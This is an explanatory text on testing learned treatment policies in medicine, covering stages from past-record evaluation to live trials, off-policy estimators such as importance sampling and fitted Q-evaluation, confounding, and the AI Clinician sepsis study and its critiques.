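# Testing autonomous treatment policies in stages, from past records to live trials

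## Learned treatment policies and the stages of testing

A treatment policy is a rule for choosing a treatment based on the information available about a patient at a given time. Doctors and nurses follow such rules every day, though many are not written into protocols. A learned treatment policy is software that derives its rule from data. It may choose an insulin dose for a person with diabetes, or an intensive care patient's infusion rate for a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Developers often build these policies with reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning in which a program searches for the actions that bring the highest total reward over time.

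Most learned treatment policies have never been tried on patients. Zhao (2026) found in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that the literature consists mainly of policies developed and scored on past records, which in acute care commonly come from one or two intensive care databases. A policy that scores well on such records still has to go through a series of tests before it is used unattended. This section defines the terms used in those tests and describes their usual order and the kinds of failure they have to find.

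### Predicting and acting

Most medical AI makes predictions. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predictive models, which address "what will happen", from policies, which address "what should be done". Testers can check a prediction by waiting for the outcome. If a model gives a patient a 30 per cent risk of readmission, testers can see whether the patient comes back, and they can compute an accuracy score over many patients. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above a randomly chosen patient who did not.

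Past records provide no such answer key for a policy, because they show only what followed the dose the clinician gave, not what would have followed the dose the software would have chosen. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI as an intervention* that the AUROC measures performance on a predictive task, not the effect of acting on the prediction. Concordance, the share of cases in which the system and a clinician choose the same action, does not measure that effect either, since a policy that copied clinicians perfectly would score 100 per cent without improving anyone's treatment.

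### Three days of insulin

In this invented example, a man with diabetes injects long-acting insulin each evening and measures his glucose each morning, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). He has been taking 10 units, and this morning his reading is 180, which is too high. Each extra unit will lower his morning glucose by 10 mg/dL in total, 5 by the next morning and 5 more by the morning after.

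The *state* is the patient information the policy uses to make its choice, here the morning blood sugar reading. The *action* is the change in that evening's dose. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, here +1 if the next morning's reading is between 70 and 130, 0 if it is higher, and −5 if it is below 70, because low blood sugar is dangerous. The *behaviour policy* is what clinicians did in the records. Suppose they added 4 units when the reading was above 130, left the dose alone between 70 and 130, and cut it by 4 units below 70. The learned policy uses the same thresholds but raises or cuts the dose by 8 units.

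| Day | Clinicians: reading, new dose | Reward | Learned policy: reading, new dose | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180, 14 units | 0 | 180, 18 units | 0 |
| 2 | 160, 18 units | +1 | 140, 26 units | −5 |
| 3 | 120, 18 units | +1 | 60, 18 units | −5 |
| 4 (reading only) | 100 | | 60 | |
| Total | | +2 | | −10 |

After one day the learned policy looks better, with a reading of 140 against 160. Its second increase then adds to the delayed half of the first, and the man wakes on day 3 with a reading of 60. The policy correctly cuts the dose, but the rest of the second increase is still taking effect and cancels the cut, so the bad decision on day 2 spoils two mornings. The *value* of a policy is its expected total reward over all the patients it would treat, written V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃] for a policy π over three days. For this one man the totals are +2 and −10.

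The designers' choice of states and actions matters as much as the learning. A state containing only the morning reading leaves out something the decision depends on, because it cannot distinguish a stable 140 from a 140 that is about to fall by another 40. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) stress in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that RL methods generally assume the state is a sufficient summary of the patient's history. A poor list of actions can also distort what a policy recommends. In the same paper's experiments, a policy whose only possible treatment was intubation (putting a breathing tube into the airway) recommended it noticeably more often than clinicians did. The excess disappeared once the policy could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

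The reward is just as easy to get wrong. If the designers had penalized only high blood sugar, deducting a point for every mg/dL above 130, the learned policy would have lost 10 points and the clinicians 30. The learned policy would have scored better even though it caused two mornings of low blood sugar.

The clinicians' cautious steps never took this patient to 60, so their records do not show how to treat him there. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it meets in use. Unlike an ordinary prediction system, the policy causes the shift by its own actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) shows how fast the resulting mistakes can accumulate. Suppose a policy learns from records in which every decision is correctly labelled, which no hospital can offer, and errs in a fraction ε of cases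 like those in the records. Over H decisions, the best available upper bound on the expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the training also covers the situations the policy brings about, the bound grows only with Hε. For 20 decisions and an error rate of 1 per cent, these terms come to 4 mistakes and 0.2.

These are worst-case guarantees, and a given policy may do much better. But as in the table, a mistake leads to an unfamiliar state where the 1 per cent error rate no longer holds, and the policy may keep making mistakes for the rest of the course. Zhao concludes that the further a policy departs from past practice, the more of it remains untested.

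### The order of the stages

Testing usually starts with off-policy evaluation, in which analysts use records of patients treated under another policy to estimate how the new one would have done. The new policy's decisions don't affect these patients, because their care is already over. This stage also shows where the records contain too few comparable decisions to support an estimate.

**Hazard tests and simulation** also avoid putting patients at risk. In a hazard test, testers give the policy cases in which a wrong answer would be dangerous. In a simulation, the policy treats computer models of patients, whose glucose or blood pressure responds to each dose. Each decision changes the condition the policy must treat next, which old records cannot reproduce. Testers can also simulate a rare crisis thousands of times. How much they learn depends on how closely the simulated patients' responses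 match those of real patients.

In **silent mode**, also known as shadow mode, the system runs on live patient data, but clinicians do not see its output, so it does not affect treatment. This is the first stage at which testers see the data the system receives on an ordinary working day, including late laboratory results and missing entries, and what it would have recommended.

In **clinician-in-the-loop** use, the system's recommendations begin to affect care, but a clinician reviews each one and decides what reaches the patient. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) draws its main distinction at this stage, calling an evaluation "live" when the decisions affect care. Testing at this stage adds information about how clinicians respond to recommendations, which they may accept, alter, delay or ignore.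 Zhao therefore treats what is being tested as a joint policy of human and machine.

A **randomised trial** is the first stage that directly measures whether patients do better with the system. It assigns patients, or whole wards, by chance to care with or without the system. Only patients in the first group are exposed to its decisions, usually in larger numbers than in earlier stages and under a fixed protocol. Random assignment tends to even out differences between the groups, including those nobody recorded, so investigators can attribute a remaining difference in outcomes to the system.

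In **autonomous use**, the system's decision takes effect without a person approving it first, so nobody is there to stop a bad dose before it reaches the patient. The system makes decisions for every patient in the service. This stage involves far more patients than any trial enrols, followed for years while the population and the standard of care change.

The order is a convention, and the stage names describe different things. "Randomised trial" refers to a method of comparison, while "silent", "clinician-in-the-loop" and "autonomous" refer to how much authority the system has. A randomised trial can test a system that only advises or one that acts alone, as trials have done with closed-loop insulin pumps, which set doses using a glucose sensor. The right pace also depends on the action. Zhao would allow cautious learning during use for a cheap, reversible action such as a reminder message,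 but would ask for prior evidence and close oversight for a drug dose. A stage transition is the decision to move a system to a stage where it can do more harm, together with the evidence required for that decision.

### How far drug trials are a model

Drug developers follow a similar sequence. They begin with laboratory and animal work, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells patients in *Step 3*, its guide to clinical research, cannot replace studies in people. Phase 1 trials then look for a safe dose, phase 2 trials look for early signs of efficacy and side effects, and phase 3 trials test efficacy at scale. Phase 4 is surveillance after approval. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) describes parallel phases for medical AI, from algorithm development at phase 0 to monitoring at phase 4. Both sequences sensibly expose few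 people before many and settle questions that are cheap to answer before those that are expensive.

The comparison fits less well in its details, and people draw it differently. Vasey and colleagues liken small live studies to phases 1 and 2. *A framework for validating AI in precision medicine* (2021), from a European consortium working on breast cancer, assigns the same two phases to tests on external data, which in its own case study come from women who have already been treated. Under that scheme, software could pass "phase II" without ever influencing a decision. *Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment* (Hernandez-Boussard, Landman and colleagues, 2025) uses phase names for the stages of a hospital's rollout, from safety through efficacy to comparison with an existing standard.

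According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of deployment studies, researchers often cite studies with very different designs as though they all supported the same claims about clinical use. Plain stage names are less likely than phase numbers to cause this confusion.

The phases of drug testing fit software imperfectly, partly because software can change in the middle of a study, while a tablet keeps its formula from phase 2 to phase 3 and for years afterwards. Vasey and colleagues accept safe, openly reported revisions during early live testing, but consider changes during a comparative trial questionable unless the protocol provides for them. For changes after approval, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer describe future modifications in advance. The plan must also cover how the manufacturer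 will develop and validate the changes and what their impact will be (Federal Register, 2024). The FDA reviews the plan once, and changes within it need no new submission. Even so, an update can reopen questions that earlier tests had settled, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that a system that keeps learning may need several phases repeated at the same time.

A recommendation from advisory software has no effect until someone reads it, believes it and acts, whereas a tablet, once the patient takes it, works whatever the doctor thinks of it. For this reason, Park and colleagues want trials to compare clinicians with the tool against clinicians without it, not clinicians against the tool alone. Removing the clinician therefore changes the treatment under test, roughly as a new formulation would change a drug. There is little published guidance on that step. The guideline by Vasey and colleagues,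 a consensus of 151 experts, covers systems that support human decisions and excludes those that replace them.

Two smaller differences matter for reading the evidence. Silent mode has no counterpart in drug development, because a drug can't be tested in patients without exposing them to its effects. *From scanner to scalpel* (2026), a framework for AI in radiology and neurosurgery, also points out that the number of patients a drug has been tested in roughly indicates its phase, whereas an algorithm may have learned from millions of records and still have no evidence from live use.

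### Six kinds of failure

The tests exist to find things that go wrong, and these fall into six kinds.

1. *A wrong estimate of benefit.* The policy looks better on paper than it is. Gottesman and colleagues saw policies for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated a course that clinicians had hardly ever tried above the ones with known bad results. A common source of such errors is confounding, the distortion that arises when something unrecorded affects both the treatment and the outcome.

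2. *A mismatch between development and live data.* Joshi and colleagues describe a model that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram. Its developers can check it only on patients who also had a heart ultrasound, because only they have a confirmed diagnosis. Among everyone who has an electrocardiogram the disease has a different prevalence, so the share of alarms that prove correct will differ as well.

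3. *Dangerous individual recommendations.* A policy can be good on average and still propose something harmful for the patient in bed four. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, give a case based on the AI Clinician, a learned policy for sepsis: some fluid losses never enter the electronic record, so the software could call for more fluid when anyone at the bedside can see that the patient is waterlogged.

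4. *Misuse or neglect by clinicians.* Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the data should overrule it. The opposite also happens, when staff tired of alerts dismiss a sound warning. Habli and colleagues see a dilemma underneath: a clinician who works out every case independently gains little from the system, and one who does not is accepting its advice blind.

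5. *No benefit, or net harm, to patients.* The software may work as designed, and staff may use it as intended, without anyone living longer or feeling better. The reward is often to blame. Zhao notes that a policy scored on length of stay can earn points by sending patients home too early.

6. *Rare or late harm after release.* A harm that strikes one patient in 10,000 has about a nine in ten chance of not appearing at all among the first 1,000 people treated. Other harms take years to develop, or begin only when the hospital changes its patients, its equipment or its standard of care.

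## Estimating a policy's value from past patient records

Off-policy evaluation estimates V(π), the expected total reward of a new policy π, from the records of patients whom clinicians treated under their own policy, called the behaviour policy. Some methods reweight these patients to resemble a group treated under π. Others use the records to predict how each patient would have fared under π.

The formulas below cover n patients, numbered i = 1 to n. At decision t, a patient is in state sₜ, receives action aₜ and then earns reward rₜ. Gᵢ is patient i's total reward over the course of treatment. π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, and b(a|s) is the probability that clinicians chose that action in that state. Many papers multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, which these formulas omit.

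### Reweighting the patients

Importance sampling gives most weight to patients whose treatment the new policy would have been more likely to choose than clinicians were. For each decision, analysts compute a ratio:

ρₜ = π(aₜ|sₜ) / b(aₜ|sₜ)

They multiply all of patient i's ratios together to get that patient's weight, wᵢ = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × ρ₃ × …, with one factor per decision. The estimate is then

IS estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ

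where Σᵢ means the sum over all patients. Suppose clinicians give a drug to one in five patients in some state, and the new policy would give it to all of them. Each treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and so stands in for four similar patients who went without. Each untreated patient gets a weight of 0.

If the probabilities b are correct, this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero over many sets of records. But hospitals don't log these probabilities, so analysts have to estimate them. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) points out that importance sampling may then be biased. Small errors also multiply across decisions, so if the estimate of b is 10 per cent too low at each of ten decisions, the patient's weight comes out almost three times too large.

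Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

WIS estimate = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

This estimate is a weighted average, so it cannot fall outside the range of outcomes in the records. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe this kind of estimate as biased but consistent, meaning that its systematic error in small samples disappears as the number of records grows. In a small sample where only one patient has any weight, for instance, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

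Both estimators have stepwise versions, which weight each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, since Thursday's dose can't affect Wednesday's glucose reading. This reduces noise when rewards arrive during the stay, but it doesn't help when the only reward is survival at the end, as in many sepsis studies.

### Ten decisions in a row

Suppose a policy always picks one definite action, and clinicians choose that same action half the time at each of ten decisions. The chance that a patient's record matches the policy at all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Of 10,000 patients, about ten have a usable record. Each of those ten has a weight of 1,024, and the rest have a weight of 0.

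The number of matches also varies by chance. The table shows three equally typical sets of 10,000 records, with survival scored as 1 and death as 0.

| Matching records | Survivors among them | IS estimate | WIS estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 10 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

The last IS estimate is a survival rate of 102 per cent. The WIS estimates look steadier, but they are still based on about ten people, so one more death would lower the estimate by ten percentage points. The number of matching records depends heavily on how often clinicians chose the policy's action. If they did so 90 per cent of the time, about 3,500 of the 10,000 records would match.

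Gottesman and colleagues ran into this problem with sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a hospital in Boston. Of the 3,855 patients in their test set, only 25 on average had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for the whole group, because a shorter stay gives clinicians fewer chances to depart from the policy. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients.

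The same filtering made a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors look better than every alternative under a stepwise weighted estimator. The only records that matched this policy came from patients who were less ill to begin with and had needed neither treatment.

### Effective sample size

Weights are rarely all equal, so counting the patients with some weight can flatter an estimate. The usual measure is the effective sample size (ESS):

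ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

If all patients with nonzero weights have the same weight, the effective sample size (ESS) is the number of those patients. If 99 of 100 patients have a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 100, the ESS is 199² / 10,099, or about 4. With 79 survivors among the 99, the weighted importance sampling (WIS) estimate of survival is about 90 per cent if the heavily weighted patient also survived and about 40 per cent if she died.

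Real weights can be even more lopsided. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis policy in which a language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes eight candidate doses and a second model, the critic, picks the one with the best predicted outcome. On 500 test patients from MIMIC-III, the policy had an effective sample size (ESS) of 1.9, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. The analysts had already limited every ratio to between 1/20 and 20, which changed 47 per cent of them.

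The ESS can also be small when treatment courses are short. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied clot-preventing drugs in 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with only two decisions per patient. The ESS was 0.21 per cent of the group, or about 94 patients. Rhee attributes this to rare treatments. Only 2.5 per cent of patients received an anticoagulant alone, so the estimate for a policy that favours it depends on very few records.

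Gottesman and colleagues use "effective sample size" for the number of patients with nonzero weight. This count is never smaller than the ESS given by the formula and can be much larger, so readers comparing papers have to check which definition applies.

### Predicting the rest of the course

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids these weights by using regression to fit a function Q̂(s,a), which estimates the total reward still to come if a patient in state s receives action a now and the new policy makes every later decision. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) introduced the method for costs in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, and it works the same way for rewards.

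1. Start with any Q̂, for instance one that is 0 everywhere.
2. For each recorded decision, compute a target yₜ = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁). Here V̂(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q̂(s,a), the average of Q̂ over the actions the new policy might choose. After the last decision V̂ is 0.
3. Fit a new Q̂ by regression, so that Q̂(sₜ,aₜ) comes as close as possible to yₜ across all the records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The first round captures the immediate reward, the second adds the next one, and so on to the end of the course.

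The final estimate averages V̂ over the patients' starting states:

FQE estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ V̂(s₁ of patient i)

A record no longer has to match the policy from beginning to end, because each decision contributes to the regression separately. But FQE assumes that the state contains everything relevant and that the chosen type of regression can represent the true Q. If the regression can't, the estimate is biased, and Jiang and Li note that this bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

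In the previous section's insulin example, clinicians never changed a dose by more than 4 units, but the learned policy added 8. Importance sampling has no matching records to weight, so the analyst can see that it has failed. FQE still estimates a value for adding 8 units by extrapolating from what happened after smaller changes. Because adding 4 units worked well at high readings, the regression might assign an even higher value to adding 8.

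Gottesman and colleagues report a real case of such optimism from a related method, which fits a model of how patients change and uses it to compute the policy's value. Survival scored +100 and death −100, and later rewards were discounted, so a value of about 50 would already have meant that nobody died. The learned policy's estimated value was 70, which would require that nobody died and that patients' stays were about half as long.

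FQE is at least better than using the values that a learning algorithm computes during training. In about 450 training runs, Rhee found that those values implied gains 5 to 131 times as large as FQE's. Rhee reports that Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 is a perfect ranking) when they ranked policies with FQE, and below 0.3 when they used the algorithm's own values.

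### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimator begins with the regression's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. In Jiang and Li's version, analysts work backwards from the last decision of each patient's record:

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × [rₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ)]

D is 0 after the last decision, and the estimate is the average of D₁ over all patients. The term in square brackets is the prediction error, which is what followed the recorded action minus what the regression predicted for it.

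Suppose clinicians give a drug to one patient in five, and the new policy would give it to all. The regression predicts that 70 per cent of treated patients survive, but 80 per cent do. Each untreated patient contributes the prediction, 0.70, to the estimate. Each treated patient contributes 0.70 plus 5 times the prediction error, which is the patient's actual outcome minus the prediction. These errors average 0.10. Averaged over all patients, the correction is 0.2 × 5 × 0.10 = 0.10, which raises the estimate to the correct 0.80.

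Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the estimator is called doubly robust: the estimate is good if either the model is accurate or the behaviour policy is known. If the weights are correct, the correction cancels the regression's mistakes, as in the example. Wrong weights don't bias the estimate when the regression is correct, because its prediction errors average zero. In hospital data, the weights and the regression are both estimated, so both can be wrong. The weights can also still make the estimate unstable, though an accurate regression reduces this because the weights then multiply small errors instead of whole outcomes.

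Pei and colleagues used a weighted form of this estimator, which divides the weights by their sum, alongside FQE. The table shows four of their comparison policies, none of which uses a language model. Survival scores +1 and death −1, so no policy's true value can exceed 1.

| Policy | Doubly robust | FQE | ESS (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates clinicians | −0.48 | 0.58 | 2.5 |
| Draws eight imitated actions, takes the critic's favourite | 0.89 | 0.77 | 1.9 |
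| Always takes the critic's favourite action | 0.93 | 0.68 | 1.1 |
| Chooses at random, favouring actions the critic rates highly | 1.14 | 0.62 | 2.7 |

One policy has an impossible score. The two methods give opposite signs for the imitator's value, even though the imitator was trained only to do what clinicians do. Small departures from the estimated behaviour policy, multiplied over a patient's stay, made the weights unreliable.

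The main policy, with the language model, had a doubly robust value of 0.88, which was 0.21 above the clinicians' (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.30). Taken literally, 0.88 would mean that deaths fell from 15 per cent to roughly 6 per cent or lower. Pei and colleagues do not interpret it as a change in mortality, which seems right given an ESS of 1.9. Their interval comes from resampling the patients while holding every fitted model fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty in the models. FQE also favoured the policy, but the doubly robust estimate contains the FQE predictions, so the two share some errors.

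### Assumptions the records cannot verify

All four estimators assume no unmeasured confounding, which means that the records contain every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. In the invented figures below, a drug lowers the death rate in both mild and severe cases, and clinicians give it mostly to severe ones.

| | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
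| Mild cases | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Severe cases | 900 | 450 (50%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 455 (45.5%) | 1,000 | 150 (15%) |

Without a record of severity, an analyst sees only the bottom row, where the drug appears to triple the death rate. When severity is recorded, importance sampling weights each treated mild case by 10 and each treated severe case by 1.11. The method correctly estimates that 27.5 per cent of patients would die if everyone received the drug and 35 per cent if nobody did.

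The usual diagnostics would not reveal the error in the analysis that omits severity. That analysis gives every treated patient the same weight, so the effective sample size (ESS) for treating everyone is 1,000. The ESS is only 360 when severity is included, so the wrong estimate looks better supported than the right one. Ten times as many records would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate. Randomisation removes the problem because chance then decides who is treated.

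Doctors often stop vasopressors because a patient has moved to comfort care, as *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out, but intensive care records don't label the goal of care. An analyst sees a drug withdrawn and a death soon after, so stopping the drug looks lethal. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) describes the assumption of no unmeasured confounding as likely to be violated in the MIMIC-III sepsis data.

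Confounding also undermines a popular shortcut, which is to plot mortality against the gap between the dose a policy recommends and the dose the patient received, and to favor the policy if deaths are lowest where the gap is zero. Gottesman and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most doses in the data were so small that the curves for these two policies and the one being evaluated looked much alike.

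The estimators also assume overlap, which means that if the new policy might choose an action for a patient, clinicians must sometimes have chosen it for comparable patients (b(a|s) > 0 whenever π(a|s) > 0). Checking the records can reveal an obvious gap but can't rule out others. For example, fifty treated patients in a group labelled "severe" may all have had healthy kidneys, in which case the data contain no evidence about treating severe patients with failing kidneys. If clinicians never give the treatment to such patients, collecting more records of the same kind won't help.

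Analysts can at least use the E-value to measure how strongly an unrecorded factor would need to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. Rhee's stroke policy had a reassuring E-value of about 18. In FQE, it scored slightly higher than physicians (by 0.0101, p = 0.0002) on a reward based mainly on disability three months after the stroke.

This disability depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. Rhee therefore predicted each patient's result from information available before treatment, and rewarded the policy only for the difference between the actual and predicted results. The gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). The subtraction might have removed some real benefit, up to 27 per cent by Rhee's conservative estimate, but that is too little to explain the drop.

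Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding. The name may be slightly misleading, since a prediction fixed at admission does not depend on which policy is used afterward. Subtracting it lowers every policy's true value by the same amount, so the gap between policies should not change. But the gap shrank, which suggests that much of the original gain came from errors in training or fitting rather than from better treatment.

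### Choosing the best of many policies

Developers usually evaluate several policies, varying the algorithm, the reward and the description of the patient, and keep the one that scores best. Suppose 20 candidates would all produce 80 per cent survival, the same as clinicians, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate will average about 89 per cent, or between 92 and 93 per cent with 100 candidates. Estimates made from the same records usually have correlated errors, which makes this overestimate smaller but doesn't remove it.

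The policies furthest from normal practice tend to have the noisiest estimates, so they are the most likely to rank first by chance. Among Pei and colleagues' four comparison policies, the highest doubly robust score is 1.14, which is an impossible value. FQE ranks the policy with that score third.

Even an arbitrary choice in the analysis can produce a different policy. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 clusters, learned a sepsis policy, and repeated the process with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The performance of reinforcement learning algorithms changed markedly with the metric and the problem setup, and in some experiments a random policy outscored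 the learned ones.

The standard protection is to split the patients into separate groups for training policies, choosing among them and scoring the chosen policy once. This is necessary because, as Jiang and Li explain, importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator stay unbiased only if the policy does not depend on the records used to evaluate it. Splitting leaves fewer patients for the final estimate, which already has too few. It also does not protect against confounding, which affects all the groups alike. And when many research teams work on the same one or two public databases, the published policies were selected from a much larger number of attempts.

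### Checking an estimate

Joshi and colleagues argue that developers of clinical AI use off-policy evaluation too little, but warn that they must test how sensitive the results are to its assumptions. Recent work offers several ways to test this. Rhee's checklist consists of a fitted Q evaluation (FQE) estimate, an effective sample size of at least 10 per cent of the patients, an E-value, a reward with the baseline prognosis removed, agreement with causal methods outside reinforcement learning, and stability across subgroups. Rhee developed it with data from one registry, and it has not been validated elsewhere. Rhee applied it to three widely cited studies, including the one that introduced the AI Clinician, and none had reported FQE.

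Comparing estimators can reveal that a result depends on the method used. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) evaluated simple sepsis policies on MIMIC-III, scoring them by organ failure, where lower is better. A standard estimator gave similar scores for always giving intravenous treatment (66.3) and never giving it (67.2). An estimator that allows for treatments missing from the record gave 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals that did not overlap. The choice between the estimators depends on whether the records actually omit treatments, which can't be determined from these scores alone.

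Agreement among the four estimators is weaker evidence than it looks because they share assumptions. Zhao treats agreement as a diagnostic and warns against using it to ignore those assumptions. In the severity example, all four would make the drug look lethal. Comparing the estimates with a simulation is more informative because simulations fail for partly different reasons. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which tests sepsis treatment on simulated patients, describes consistency between the two as stronger evidence than either alone. But a simulator that learned from the same records can have the same confounding.

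Another approach is to fill the gaps in the records by asking experts what would have happened under a different treatment. Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2026) caution in *CANDOR* that these annotations are often imperfect and can make the estimates worse.

The most dependable way to get a usable estimate is to evaluate a policy close to what clinicians already do. For 571 patients at a second hospital, in Beijing, Pei and colleagues blended each candidate policy with the clinicians' estimated behaviour until the ESS reached at least a tenth of the validation patients and no single patient carried more than a tenth of the weight. In MIMIC-III, letting the critic choose among eight imitated actions had raised the FQE value of a purely numerical policy from 0.58 to 0.77. The Beijing comparison was better supported but showed no such gain, with the value going from 0.24 to 0.22. The blending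 may have hidden a real advantage, since it makes all the candidates more alike. The Beijing policies also controlled only the vasopressor.

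## Sepsis policies tested on hospital records

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure falls, and the organs get too little oxygen. Doctors give intravenous fluids to refill the circulation, and vasopressors such as norepinephrine to tighten the vessels. Excess fluid collects in the tissues and can impair the organs, while high vasopressor doses can strain the heart. Doctors usually aim for a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) of at least 65 mmHg, but trials of different pressure targets have found no difference in deaths. Nobody has settled how much fluid a given patient needs, when to start a vasopressor or how to balance the two. Treatment therefore varies widely, so a learning algorithm can compare different treatments of similar patients.

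### Building the AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used 17,083 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III to develop a policy for giving intravenous fluids and vasopressors. The data covered 48 variables, from age and existing illnesses to blood pressure and laboratory results. They took up to 72 hours of data for each patient, starting a day before the estimated onset of sepsis, and divided it into four-hour steps. They set aside a fifth of the admissions and built the policy from the rest.

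1. A clustering algorithm sorted the four-hour records into 750 groups of similar records, which became the patient states. Death and discharge were two further states.
2. The team divided fluid doses into five levels (none, plus four ranges that each held a quarter of the remaining doses) and did the same for vasopressors. Five times five gives 25 possible actions.
3. They counted how often patients in each state who received each action moved to each other state, and turned the counts into probabilities. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
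4. A course of treatment earned +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, with nothing before the end. Each four-hour delay reduced a reward's worth by 1 per cent.
5. An algorithm called policy iteration started from a random policy, calculated the value of every state under it, switched each state to its best action, and repeated this until nothing changed.

The team did this 500 times, each time with a different random sample of the admissions. They used weighted importance sampling to score each policy on patients it had not learned from, and kept the policy whose score had the highest lower confidence bound. The chosen policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave.

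### The test on a second database

The second set of records came from a Philips database of American intensive care units. The team excluded 331 of its 459 units because of gaps in the data, which left 79,073 admissions. This database had no 90-day follow-up, so the team used death in hospital as the outcome instead of death within 90 days. On the scale from −100 to +100, the median estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. Doctors had patients on vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30 per cent.

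Taken literally, a value of 84.5 means that no more than about 8 per cent of patients would die. If courses lasted about 14 steps, the average in MIMIC-III, accounting for the discount on later rewards brings the figure closer to 2 per cent. The actual death rate was 16.4 per cent. Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years, so much of this large apparent improvement probably comes from the estimator.

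One of their own checks, which kept the AI policy fixed and re-estimated the doctors' behaviour from 500 different clusterings, also gave a weaker result. The AI policy's lower confidence bound was above the doctors' upper bound in 66.4 per cent of these analyses. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the AI policy's value was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians".

The paper's other main finding was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations. The team took the difference between the given and recommended doses at each step, averaged it over each patient's stay, and plotted hospital deaths against that average. Doctors had treated all these patients without seeing the recommendations, so the plot compares patients whose doctors happened to agree with the software to those whose doctors didn't, and no group was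 treated by the AI Clinician. Gottesman and colleagues had shown that even a random policy can produce the same U-shaped curve.

Averaging makes the comparison even less strict, because a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match. The team acknowledged this the following year.

### The critics and the reply

Gottesman and colleagues had run experiments on a very similar set-up, with 750 clusters, 25 actions and four-hour steps, some months before the AI Clinician paper appeared. Gottesman's co-authors included three of the AI Clinician's developers. Jeter, Josef and colleagues criticised the published system directly in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They did not have its code at the time, so they built their own version from the records of 5,366 MIMIC-III patients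 who had all received both fluids and vasopressors.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a different model trained on different patients cannot show whether their results reproduce. They are right, but most of the criticisms concern the published design and don't depend on the re-created model. They also described their system as "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses. Researchers have since run hazard tests on it and studied it on live data and at the bedside.

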